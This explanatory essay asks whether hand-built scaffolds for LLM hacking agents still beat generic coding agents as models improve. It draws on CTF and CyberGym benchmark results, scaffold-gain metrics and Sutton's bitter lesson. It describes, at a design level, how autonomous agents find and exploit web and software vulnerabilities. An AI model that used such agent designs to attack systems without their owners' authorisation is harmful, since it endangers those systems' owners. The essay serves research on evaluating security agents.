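# Whether hand-built scaffolds for AI hacking agents keep their advantage as models improve

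## What a scaffold does, and what losing its advantage would mean

An AI hacking agent is software that uses a large language model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security firms and researchers build these agents mainly for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises a simulated attack to learn where the system is weak. Each agent consists of an underlying model and a scaffold. The underlying model is the language model, which takes in and produces text. The scaffold is everything around the model that turns its text into action: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and stopping rules. Many authors call the scaffold a harness, including Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*.

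Some scaffolds are specialised: they are built for security work, with attack planners, security roles, exploit modules or a fixed workflow. Others belong to generic agents, usually coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which have a shell for running commands, sometimes a browser, and no security-specific components. Research on specialised scaffolds has grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on hacking agents and their benchmarks, nearly all from 2023 or later. Over the same years, the underlying models became far more capable, and the generic agents improved with them. Whether specialised scaffolds are still worth building is now in dispute. The answer matters to anyone paying for that engineering, and to anyone judging whether a successful attack reflects the scaffold's design or the model's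 ability.

Scaffolds can make a large difference. Gertler and colleagues cite a result from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a scaffold made for the benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the gap may not persist with newer models.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command. After a request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. In a hacking evaluation,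 the run also ends if it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The prompt grows with every step because the scaffold resends the whole history each time. Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary when it gets too long for the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). So even a generic agent contains design decisions that affect what it can do over a long attack.

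A capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called the flag, shows how much further a specialised scaffold goes. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 web CTF tasks. One target was a practice shop in a sealed container. The shop did not check that a receipt belonged to the visitor viewing it, and one customer's receipt contained the flag.

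Bouchari and colleagues' simplest design, the Executor, is close to a generic agent. It has one model, a prompt that describes the job, a tool for shell commands and another for Python scripts. In the trace they published, the agent had confirmed the weakness by step 9. It then guessed at pages that mostly did not exist, before returning to the weakness and reaching the flag at step 22. The scaffold did not require it to follow up a confirmed weakness before looking for others.

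In their fullest design, a reconnaissance component explores the shop, and a Planner names the likely type of weakness and writes a plan of attack. The Executor proposes one action at a time, with a written reason. Before the action runs, an Evaluator (another call to a language model) compares the reason with the plan and gives it a score. A low score blocks the action and returns advice to the Executor, at most three times per action. Other systems check after the action. For example, MAPTA, a specialised web-testing agent, has a validation role that accepts a finding only after a working demonstration.

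People settled a good deal here before the agent ever met the shop. They decided that exploration precedes planning, that there is always a written plan, that a second opinion is worth its price on every action, and that three objections are enough. A generic agent leaves most of this to the model during the run. Codex has a planning tool, but the model may never call it. Claude Code can start sub-agents with their own instructions, yet in Bouchari and colleagues' runs it rarely did, and relied almost entirely on reading files and running shell commands. For a specialised scaffold to lose its advantage would mean that the model, left to itself, now makes these decisions about as well as the designers did. (Readers who know the "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods eventually overtake hand-built expertise, will recognise the expectation.)

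### Scaffold parts by the job they do

"Scaffold" covers very different kinds of help, and a better model need not make all of them redundant at once.

| Job | What builders of specialised scaffolds add | What a generic agent typically has |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying security knowledge | Attack guidance, a searchable store of known weaknesses, exploit modules | What the model learned in training, perhaps web search |
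| Planning | A planner role, an attack tree, an estimate of difficulty | An optional to-do list |
| Remembering state | A structured record of machines, accounts and findings | The conversation, its summaries, files that the model writes |
| Running tools reliably | Tools with fixed inputs and outputs, or a toolkit: high-level actions that carry out low-level attack steps for the model | A shell |
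| Checking results | An evaluator or validator | Whatever tests the model chooses to run |
| Spending more attempts | Automatic restarts, parallel runs, search over several branches | One run, until the model stops |

He et al. find four of these jobs recurring in scaffolds for particular attack domains: encoding the state formally, injecting domain knowledge, restricting the available actions, and verifying results with a custom check. They judge that the gains are largely limited to narrow classes of tasks.

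It is hard to tell which job a failing agent needed done. Bouchari and colleagues' agents solved none of the three tasks on cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, although the Planner had recognised all three. The researchers attribute the failures to the lack of a browser, which would make this a tool problem that better reasoning could not fix. However, in *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), plain Codex with the same model, GPT-5, succeeded in 72% of its attempts at 23 cross-site scripting tasks from the same benchmark, without any browser-checking component. The task selections and the machines differed, so the two results can both be right, but the missing browser now looks like a weaker explanation.

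Unlike a scaffold's other jobs, making more attempts requires no security expertise, since anyone can run a generic agent twice. A scaffold that restarts after each failure may score well because of the extra attempts, so a fair comparison has to give the scaffold and the generic agent the same number of attempts.

### Measuring the scaffold gain

The scaffold gain is the specialised scaffold's success rate minus the generic agent's, with both running the same model on the same tasks. Dhakal and colleagues call it the "architecture residual". The comparison is model-matched so that a gain from a better model can't be mistaken for a gain from a better scaffold.

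How much better a specialised scaffold looks also depends on which generic agent it is compared with. With GPT-5, Dhakal and colleagues' plain Codex solved 70 of 104 web tasks on its first pass, while two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, solved 57 and 58. Part of Codex's lead may come from OpenAI making both the agent and the model. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers often train models further with particular harnesses, which makes the two harder to separate.

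Subtracting the generic agent's success rate, *g*, from the specialised scaffold's, *s*, is only one way to express the gain. In an invented example, the generic agent solves 50% of the tasks and the specialised scaffold solves 60% with an older model, while with a newer model they solve 80% and 88%.

| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | *s* − *g* | 10 | 8 |
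| Share of failures removed | (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) | 20% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*g* / (1 − *g*)] | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The gain shrank in points and grew on the other two measures. Economists would call model and scaffold substitutes if a better model lowers the gain and complements if it raises it. Here, the answer depends on the measure. The same problem arises in medical trials that combine two treatments. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) notes that if two treatments do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that when two causes affect the same outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale.

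Real figures show the same ambiguity in a milder form. Dhakal and colleagues report a gain of 9.6 points for MAPTA with GPT-5 and 5.2 points for PentestGPT V2, another specialised system, with the newer GPT-5.2. The gain in points is almost half lower, but as a share of the plain agent's failures it drops only from 29% to 26%, and the odds ratio drops only from 1.6 to 1.4. These are two different scaffolds, so the figures don't establish a trend on any of these measures. Points are the right measure of how many more tasks a scaffold will solve. When judging whether a scaffold is becoming redundant, the other two measures deserve at least as much weight, and a claim that its advantage is shrinking is much safer when all three fall.

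A ceiling effect occurs when the weaker system already solves nearly every task, leaving little room for a stronger one to do better. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex solved 96 of the 104 tasks (92.3%) on each of two passes, so a scaffold could add at most 7.7 points. If a scaffold multiplied the odds of success by 1.6, as MAPTA did with GPT-5, it would add just under 3 points, or about three tasks. Six tasks changed between solved and unsolved across the two GPT-5.5 passes, so chance alone could hide a gain of that size.

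Chance is also the reason for reporting more than one success rate. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but not the same 70. It solved 59 tasks twice and 81 at least once, which gives a pass@1 of 67.3% and a pass@2 of 77.9%. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, the agent would have solved about 89% of them in two passes. The actual share was lower because the failures cluster on the same hard tasks.

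*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator for pass@k that researchers can use when they have more than *k* attempts at a task. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, pass@k for that task is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways of choosing *k* attempts. This is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include at least one success. Raising the observed failure rate to the power *k* and subtracting the result from 1 is simpler, but gives estimates that are too low on average.

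Comparing a single-attempt success rate with one that allows several attempts produces false ties. Bouchari and colleagues report that Claude Code solved 19 of their 30 tasks, as many as their own designs. But Claude Code had one attempt per task, while their designs had three and were credited with a task if any attempt succeeded. Claude Code also ran a different model, Claude Opus 4.5. The tie shows that a generic agent can be a serious competitor, but it doesn't measure how much a scaffold improves performance.

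### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that scaffolds are losing their advantage may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the gain shrinks on a fixed set of tasks. To support this, researchers would have to run the same specialised scaffold and the same generic agent on the same tasks with a series of models, and find that the gap narrows by more than the ceiling on scores can explain. In software repair, for example, *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares scaffolds against a deliberately minimal agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, the gain from two fuller scaffolds fell, from 13.6 points to 5.5 for OpenHands and from 9.6 to 4.1 for SWE-agent.

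A stronger claim is that the gain from specialised scaffolds shrinks even on the hardest current tasks. It matters because a scaffold builder could accept the weaker claim and answer that nobody needs help with last year's problems. Testing the stronger claim requires fresh tasks for each generation of models, hard enough that the current generic agent usually fails. Researchers must choose these tasks without looking at the runs they are about to compare. If they keep the tasks that the generic agent has just failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and almost any second system will appear to do better.

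Evidence from outside security suggests that as models improve, a scaffold's advantage can shrink on easy tasks but grow on hard ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested several scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. The prediction held only in one slice of the data from the easier level. At the harder level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. Models from other companies did not show the same benefit from a multi-agent design, so this result may be specific to one model family. Even so, it is reason enough to require evidence before concluding that the advantage shrinks on hard tasks.

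A specialised scaffold could also lose its advantage in solve rate but remain cheaper or more reliable. Bouchari and colleagues found something close to this with GPT-5. All three of their designs solved 19 of 30 tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3), but the bare Executor solved 12 of them every time and the full design 16. The full design also cost less, averaging $0.59 per task against the Executor's $0.90, though it was slower, at about 15 minutes per task against under 6. The solve rates were equal only at pass@3. In single runs, the Executor succeeded 50% of the time and the full design 59%. Because the fuller designs were tested with only one model, we can't tell whether the gap was larger with earlier models.

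The easiest claim to demonstrate is that a new generic agent beats an old specialised one, because it takes only two scores. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on the benchmark where PentestGPT V2 had reported 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is useful to a security team choosing between those two packages, but it doesn't measure the scaffold gain because the model and the scaffold both change. In the invented case above, the generic agent with the newer model beats the specialised scaffold with the older model by 80% to 60%, but the specialised scaffold would have reached 88% with the newer model.

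## Arguments that better models make scaffolds unnecessary, and arguments that they do not

People expected hand-built expertise to lose its advantage long before hacking agents existed. The best-known version of this argument is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

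### What Sutton claims

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs had similar success some 20 years later, once they combined search with a learned estimate of who was winning. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

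Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers often build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even inhibit progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from applying more computation to search (trying many options and scoring them) and to learning.

His explanation is that researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve performance. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. He accepts that using human knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, but says the two tend to conflict in practice, because time spent on one is lost to the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make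 extra computation harder to use.

"The Bitter Lesson" leaves more room for hand-built scaffolds than its reputation suggests. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a specialised scaffold that beats a generic agent today is consistent with his argument. He also sets no timetable, and the change in language processing took decades, so the essay can't be used to show that the advantage has already gone. Even the vision systems he admires keep a little human design in the form of convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across a whole image.

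### How far the lesson applies to scaffolds

Sutton's essay distinguishes human knowledge from computation. A scaffold can contain either, so the essay is not a general argument for models over scaffolds.

Sutton's argument counts most directly against the parts of a scaffold that build in knowledge, such as a hand-written attack plan, a fixed set of security roles, or a rule that the agent must finish exploring before it attacks. A model with enough training may learn when to follow or break such rules.

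By contrast, a scaffold that launches fifty runs, or returns to a promising point and tries several continuations, is doing the kind of search that Sutton recommends, and it can search more as computation gets cheaper. Search also needs an automatic way to tell good candidates from bad ones, such as the rules for winning in chess or the flag in a CTF task. A real penetration test has no flag, so the scaffold needs a component that tests each suspected weakness and observes the result. Without one, fifty attempts may produce fifty reports that a person must check by hand.

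A team of agents uses a lot of computation, but people have usually decided what each agent does. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that many approaches in his field had been "very heuristic" and had not followed the bitter lesson.

Sutton, whose lesson is cited as a reason to trust language models, doubts that they follow it at all, according to a blog essay by Peike Li. The essay quotes him from a September 2025 interview: "The large language models are learning from training data. It's not learning from experience." The next model may still absorb a scaffold's expertise, but Sutton's historical cases give only indirect support for that prediction about language models.

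### What a good interface can add

In 2024, the case for engineering the software around a model looked strong. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interfaces. Models struggled with the ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for editing a few lines of a file and gives no feedback on an invalid edit. The researchers replaced it with a few commands for searching, viewing and editing files. These returned short reports, and the editor rejected changes that introduced syntax errors.

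With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 software-repair tasks. An agent with only a shell solved 11.0% with a worked demonstration in its prompt and 7.3% without one, so SWE-agent's advantage was 7 or 10.7 percentage points, respectively. The special edit command mattered most, and SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3% without it.

The agent solved 12.0% of the tasks with one search tool the researchers tried, against 15.7% with no search tool. The tool showed results one at a time, as text editors for people do, and the agent tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. The designers had copied an interface that suits people, which is close to the mistake Sutton warns about.

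The same team now maintains a much simpler agent whose only tool is a shell. Its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, describes much of the 2024 interface as "not needed at all to build a useful agent" and reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. That is good evidence that a capable model can do well with only a shell, but it doesn't show that a better interface wouldn't help. *Beyond the Model* added four structured file tools to this agent, and the agent's score on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch, rose by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

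### Information that a model cannot contain

One argument for scaffolds is that three of their parts will remain useful however capable models become: a record of the network's state, a live verifier, and fresh contexts for subtasks. A model's weights (the numbers that training sets) cannot include which machines are on a network the model has never seen, or which accounts work there. The model also cannot be sure that an attack succeeds until something tries it. And a long attack can produce more text than the context window holds.

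This is a good argument for a scaffold but a weaker one for a specialised scaffold, because a generic agent can also run tests and keep notes if its model issues the commands.

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, a post by a security company, shows how a model may neglect a useful ability. The company's engineers worked on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. When they let their agent observe the target program's internal behaviour as it ran, success on 50 development tasks rose only from about 38% to 41%, because the agent often ignored the new ability. Giving the job to a dedicated agent raised success to 48%, and subagents with clean contexts brought it to about 51%. Three points on 50 tasks is only one or two tasks, so the smaller steps could be chance. The overall gain is harder to dismiss: the finished system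 reached about 53% on some 1,320 tasks, while the engineers' baseline agent with the same main model, GPT-5, had managed 30% on the development set.

Anthropic then reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 50% on CyberGym. depthfirst cites this as evidence that better models and better systems are "additive", but it had not run its system with Opus 4.5. The system might have added another 20 points to the new model's score, or the model might already have been handling most of the system's tasks by itself.

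Anthropic describes something like the second possibility in an engineering post about coding agents that run for hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, so the scaffold cleared the context and started a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 had largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The need for fresh context therefore looks less permanent than the argument from weights suggests, because it depends partly on how well a model handles a long history.

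A durable record is more likely to remain useful as models improve. Anthropic's hosted agents keep a complete log of each session outside the context window, so the agent can recover details that a summary left out. The company commits to keeping the log, but not to any particular way of choosing what the model sees from it, because it cannot predict what future models will need.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer behind a coding scaffold stopped dividing the work into short sprints but kept the planner and a separate evaluator. Without the planner, the model built less ambitious applications. The evaluator still found features that looked finished but did not work, though it was worth its cost only on tasks beyond what the model did reliably alone. The engineer concluded that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". This is one developer's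 experience with a handful of applications, none of which involved hacking.

### How a fixed workflow can hold back a stronger model

A component that a model no longer needs may only waste money, but it can also make the agent less effective. A compulsory planning stage uses time and tokens that the model could have spent on the attack. If a toolkit has no action for an unusual weakness, the model may be unable to exploit that weakness unless it can fall back on a shell. An evaluator that checks every action against a plan, as in Bouchari and colleagues' fullest design, may block a good idea because the plan is wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's engineer kept the planner's instructions general because a wrong technical detail at the start would have spread through everything built on it.

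Summarizing an agent's context can also hurt its performance. In *Beyond the Model*, context compression cut token use by more than half but lowered ProgramBench scores by 4.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers say scores fell because compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later.

A tuned workflow may improve an agent's results on a single attempt but narrow what it can eventually solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an automatically optimised harness that raised pass@1 but left the agent less able to solve harder problems than it was with the original harness. This is plausibly because a tight workflow makes every attempt follow a similar approach, so repeated attempts add less variety. An attacker who can try many times would care more about the hard problems than about pass@1.

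A better model may not work around a scaffold's faults. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failure, such as idling or running out of turns, and that these patterns recurred with both models tested. Two models are too few to show that the faults would persist across model generations.

### A toy model of step reliability

The same toolkit can be nearly useless to one model, vital to a better one, and nearly useless again to a still better one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If a toolkit cuts *n* from 32 to 8, the scaffold gain is *p*⁸ − *p*³², which is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1 and peaks in between. Incalmo, a toolkit for attacks on networks of several machines, follows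 this idea of reducing the number of steps.

| Reliability per step, *p* | Success in 32 steps | Success in 8 steps | Gain in points | Gain if the toolkit cuts 128 steps to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 43.0% | 40 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 92.3% | 20 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 96.8% | 99.2% | 2 | 9 |

The weakest model nearly always fails and the strongest nearly always succeeds, with or without the toolkit, so the gain peaks between them. With *x* = *p*⁸, the gain is *x* − *x*⁴, which is largest when 4*x*³ = 1, or *x* ≈ 0.63 and *p* ≈ 0.944. At that point the agent succeeds about 16% of the time alone and 63% with the toolkit, a gain of 47 points.

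If the toolkit divides the number of steps by four, its advantage peaks at the same height for any length of attack, but longer attacks need a better model to reach that peak. For an attack of 128 steps, the peak comes at *p* ≈ 0.986. At *p* = 0.99, the toolkit's advantage is already past its peak on the short attack and still close to it on the long one. A study that uses only short tasks could easily conclude that a toolkit is becoming unnecessary when it has barely begun to help on long ones.

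For the 32-step attack, the other two measures of the gain move in opposite directions. As *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.999, the share of failures removed rises from 6% to about 75%, while the odds ratio falls from over 5,000 to about 4. The gain in points is small at the top of the range because the success rate is already near 100% without the scaffold.

Real attacks break all of the model's assumptions, and it matters which one fails:

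- **No recovery.** If the agent can retry each failed step once, with an independent chance of success, a reliability of 0.7 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.99. The toolkit's gain rises from 6 points to 42 for the weaker model and falls from 40 to 20 for the better one. Recovery therefore moves the peak towards weaker models. It can also come from the scaffold: Starace found that structured scaffolds recovered from errors in the middle of a run more often than a simple loop did on harder questions.
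- **Independent steps.** Failures often share a cause. If a model doesn't understand a weakness, it may fail however few steps the attack takes. In the extreme case, all steps succeed or fail together and the toolkit adds nothing. But if early mistakes or a crowded context make later steps less reliable, shortening the attack helps more than the formula implies.
- **Equally hard steps.** Suppose the toolkit takes over 24 steps that the model already gets right 99.9% of the time, and leaves it eight steps at 90%. The gain is then 1 point instead of 40.
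- **Equally reliable tools.** Suppose the toolkit's eight actions each succeed 99% of the time, whichever model uses them. The toolkit lifts a model with *p* = 0.9 from 3% to 92%. A model with *p* = 0.999 would have succeeded 97% of the time without it, so the same toolkit now costs about 5 points.

### When the model and the scaffold are substitutes or complements

A scaffold tends to substitute for a model's ability when it does a job the model does badly, such as planning, and to complement that ability when a weak model cannot use the scaffold properly. In the toy model, measured in points, the toolkit is a complement up to *p* ≈ 0.944 and a substitute above it. Whether a scaffold is a substitute or a complement therefore depends on the models and the tasks.

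Results from outside security support both arguments. Some suggest that scaffolds and similar methods help only models that are already capable enough to use them. Brown argues that extra thinking time helps only once a model has a certain level of ability, just as a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without improving. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a more informative harness raised GPT-5 Mini's score on one hard task from 17.1 to 61.0, while open-source models mostly stayed at zero. Checking work can also require ability. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), models reviewed their own proposed steps before carrying them out. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and the changes did more harm than good.

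The evidence that better models can replace scaffolds comes mainly from routine coding. *Beyond the Model* compared a simple shell agent with the fuller OpenCode on repairs to existing software. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared how 13 models performed in their own harnesses and in a generic one. Models with higher scores on an intelligence index tended to lose less in the generic harness. The relationship is weak (R² = 0.304, *p* = 0.051), and two models with index scores of 42 and 41 lost 9.8 and 0.8 points respectively.

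Some results fit the toy model. On the same repair tasks, OpenCode added little for DeepSeek-R1 and more for the middle models in the DeepSeek series. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 34.3% against the shell agent's 33.7%, a difference of about two tasks in 300. On the longer, more open-ended tasks, only the stronger models in each family gained from OpenCode. Starace's results for Claude Opus 4.7 also fit, with a gap between the best and worst scaffolds of 3 points on easier questions and 28 on harder ones. However, those figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. When every run is included, the contrast nearly disappears, with gaps of 13 and 14 points.

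*It's Not the Capability* (2026), which covers 432 runs, reports that a leading chat model did better with a light harness and a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one. The best harness for a model may therefore depend as much on how developers trained the model as on how capable it is.

If these arguments are right, specialised scaffolds for hacking agents should lose their advantage first on short web tasks. As Dhakal and colleagues point out, an agent can do much of the work on these tasks by writing ordinary programs, which coding models are trained to do. Attacks that cross several machines take more steps and require the agent to keep track of more, so a scaffold's advantage should last longer there.

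## Score records on long-running hacking benchmarks

The published scores on a benchmark used for a year or more are easy to collect, and they show how soon a generic agent reached a level that once required a specialised one. But successive entries usually change the model as well as the scaffold, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Several other factors can change a score just as much.

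### InterCode-CTF and a supposedly plain agent

InterCode-CTF is now mainly of historical interest. Its 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 study, and Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of the 81 that Google DeepMind used. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported solving 72 of the 100 with EnIGMA, a specialised agent whose main novelty was a set of tools for using interactive programs such as debuggers.

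Less than three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported solving 81 of 85 tasks (95%) without any interactive tools. The researchers, from Palisade Research, started with the benchmark's own simple agent. It could take ten actions per task, saw only its last five actions and their results, and received at most 500 characters of each result. They made six main changes:

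- The agent kept its full history and saw up to 3,500 characters of each result.
- The model had to reply in a fixed format, which prevented invalid commands and badly formatted flags.
- The machine came with extra security and mathematics tools.
- The model wrote down a thought before each action, a method called ReAct.
- Runs could last 30 turns, with one planning step by a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview.
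- The agent had five attempts at each task.

With GPT-4o, the starting agent solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt. After the first four changes, the same model solved 71, still in one attempt of about ten turns. Longer runs and the planning step brought the total to 76, and five attempts brought it to 81.

The agent had no security roles, exploit modules or attack plans written by people. Only the extra tools were specific to security, and without them it still solved 78 tasks. Most of the other changes are now standard in coding agents. When Turtayev and colleagues undid one change at a time, the agent solved eight fewer tasks with the old command format and three fewer without the planning step. Those tests allowed five attempts per task, which may hide part of each change's effect, and a difference of three tasks could be chance.

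More complex scaffolds did not always solve more tasks. The most elaborate one the researchers tried explored several continuations of an attack and kept the most promising, but it solved 62 tasks in one attempt, nine fewer than ReAct.

The study is good evidence that an agent could do well on these tasks without EnIGMA's special tools. But general-purpose scaffolding nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, so the study doesn't give much reason to think that scaffolds hardly mattered.

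The gap between EnIGMA's 72% and Palisade's 95% is also smaller than it looks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, one more than Palisade's ReAct agent solved in a single attempt. When stuck, an early agent also sometimes submitted flags from other tasks, a possible sign that OpenAI's models had seen part of the benchmark in training, which Turtayev and colleagues could not rule out.

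### What took CyberGym from 28% to 53%

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is larger and closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found in 188 open-source projects. In the standard setting, Level 1, the agent receives a short description of a flaw and the unrepaired source code. It must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

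The first scores were low. OpenHands, a generic coding agent, solved 17.9% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. On a random subset of 300 tasks, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its score from 7.7% to 22.0% in the same scaffold.

Wang and colleagues also compared four agents using the same model, GPT-4.1, and a budget of about $2 per task. EnIGMA and another agent designed for CTF tasks did about as well as OpenHands and Codex, so EnIGMA's tools gave it no clear advantage on this different kind of task. Counting every task that at least one agent solved, the combined score was 18.4%, nearly twice the best individual score. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of complementary strengths, though some of the increase must come from making four attempts at each task.

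In late 2025, depthfirst credited its system's better design with raising the best published score from about 28% to about 53%. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the lower score, 28.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of $2 per task. depthfirst ran its system mainly on GPT-5 and tested it only on tasks in one of the benchmark's two formats. The two scores therefore differ in model and tasks as well as scaffold.

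depthfirst's development runs on 50 tasks give a better idea of where the gain came from. Its baseline agent solved about 22% with Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with GPT-5, so the choice of model accounts for 8 points. Almost 8 more came from explaining the test to the agent. Agents had been submitting plausible inputs, seeing no crash and deciding that the test setup must be broken. Once the prompt told them that a correct input would crash the program, they kept trying. This is a fact about the benchmark rather than security expertise, and anyone could put it in a generic agent's prompt.

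Most of the rest, about 13 points, came from the specialised parts: observation of the running program, an agent dedicated to it, and subagents. The dedicated agent traces how data reaches the flawed function and passes a summary to a second agent, which writes the inputs and can test up to 50 at once. depthfirst acknowledges that it designed the system specifically for CyberGym and that the score is not directly comparable with those of more generic agents.

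Giving a model more attempts can raise its score by more than this system did. Anthropic removed the cost limit, ran Sonnet 4.5 on each task 30 times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The score rose from 28.9% to 66.7%, and each task cost about $45.

The 50% that Anthropic later reported for Claude Opus 4.5 came from the company's own agent, according to Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a collection of published results. Wizwand lists Sonnet 4.5 at 28.9% with the same agent. If Anthropic kept the agent and the budget much the same, the better model produced most of that 22-point rise, which is about as large as the rise depthfirst achieved with GPT-5 held fixed. But results listed under the same agent may have had different setups. Wizwand also lists OpenHands with GPT-5 on high reasoning at 39.4%, while Wang and colleagues measured 22.0% for nominally the same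 agent and model on their subset. The 17-point difference is presumably due to the tasks and settings.

### CyberGym scores in 2026

In 2026, scores passed 80%, and the highest reported scores came from specialised systems. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents. Some look for flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to prove the finding by triggering a crash. Microsoft claims the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model rather than in any single model.

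Microsoft rebuilt MDASH a few weeks later, as its *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes. In August, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) announced a version with Microsoft's own security model. The figures for single-model entries come from *CyberGym*, an online summary of Anthropic's results; depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*; and TrendAI, a security company with a competing system.

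| Reported in 2026 | Underlying model | Agent | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | 67% | *CyberGym* |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not named | 83.1% | depthfirst |
| May | Several generally available models | MDASH | 88.45% | Microsoft |
| June | Same models as in May | MDASH, rebuilt | 96.5%, any crash | Microsoft |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not named | 84.5% | TrendAI |
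| August | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | MDASH | 96%, any crash | Suleyman and Gallot |

For the single-model entries, these sources name the model but not the agent. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* describes Mythos as a single model inside an agent framework, which does not show how much security engineering the framework contains.

The "any crash" rule gives a system credit for crashing the program through any flaw, including one it wasn't asked to find. Suleyman and Gallot also give the August system's results under two stricter rules. It scores 90.4% if at least one of its inputs must trigger the intended flaw, and 86.3% if it must choose a single input to submit. Microsoft's chart compares the 96% with four rival systems, the best of which scored 85.6%. The August system's lead is about 10 points under the loosest rule, but would be under 1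 point under the strictest if the rival's score stayed the same.

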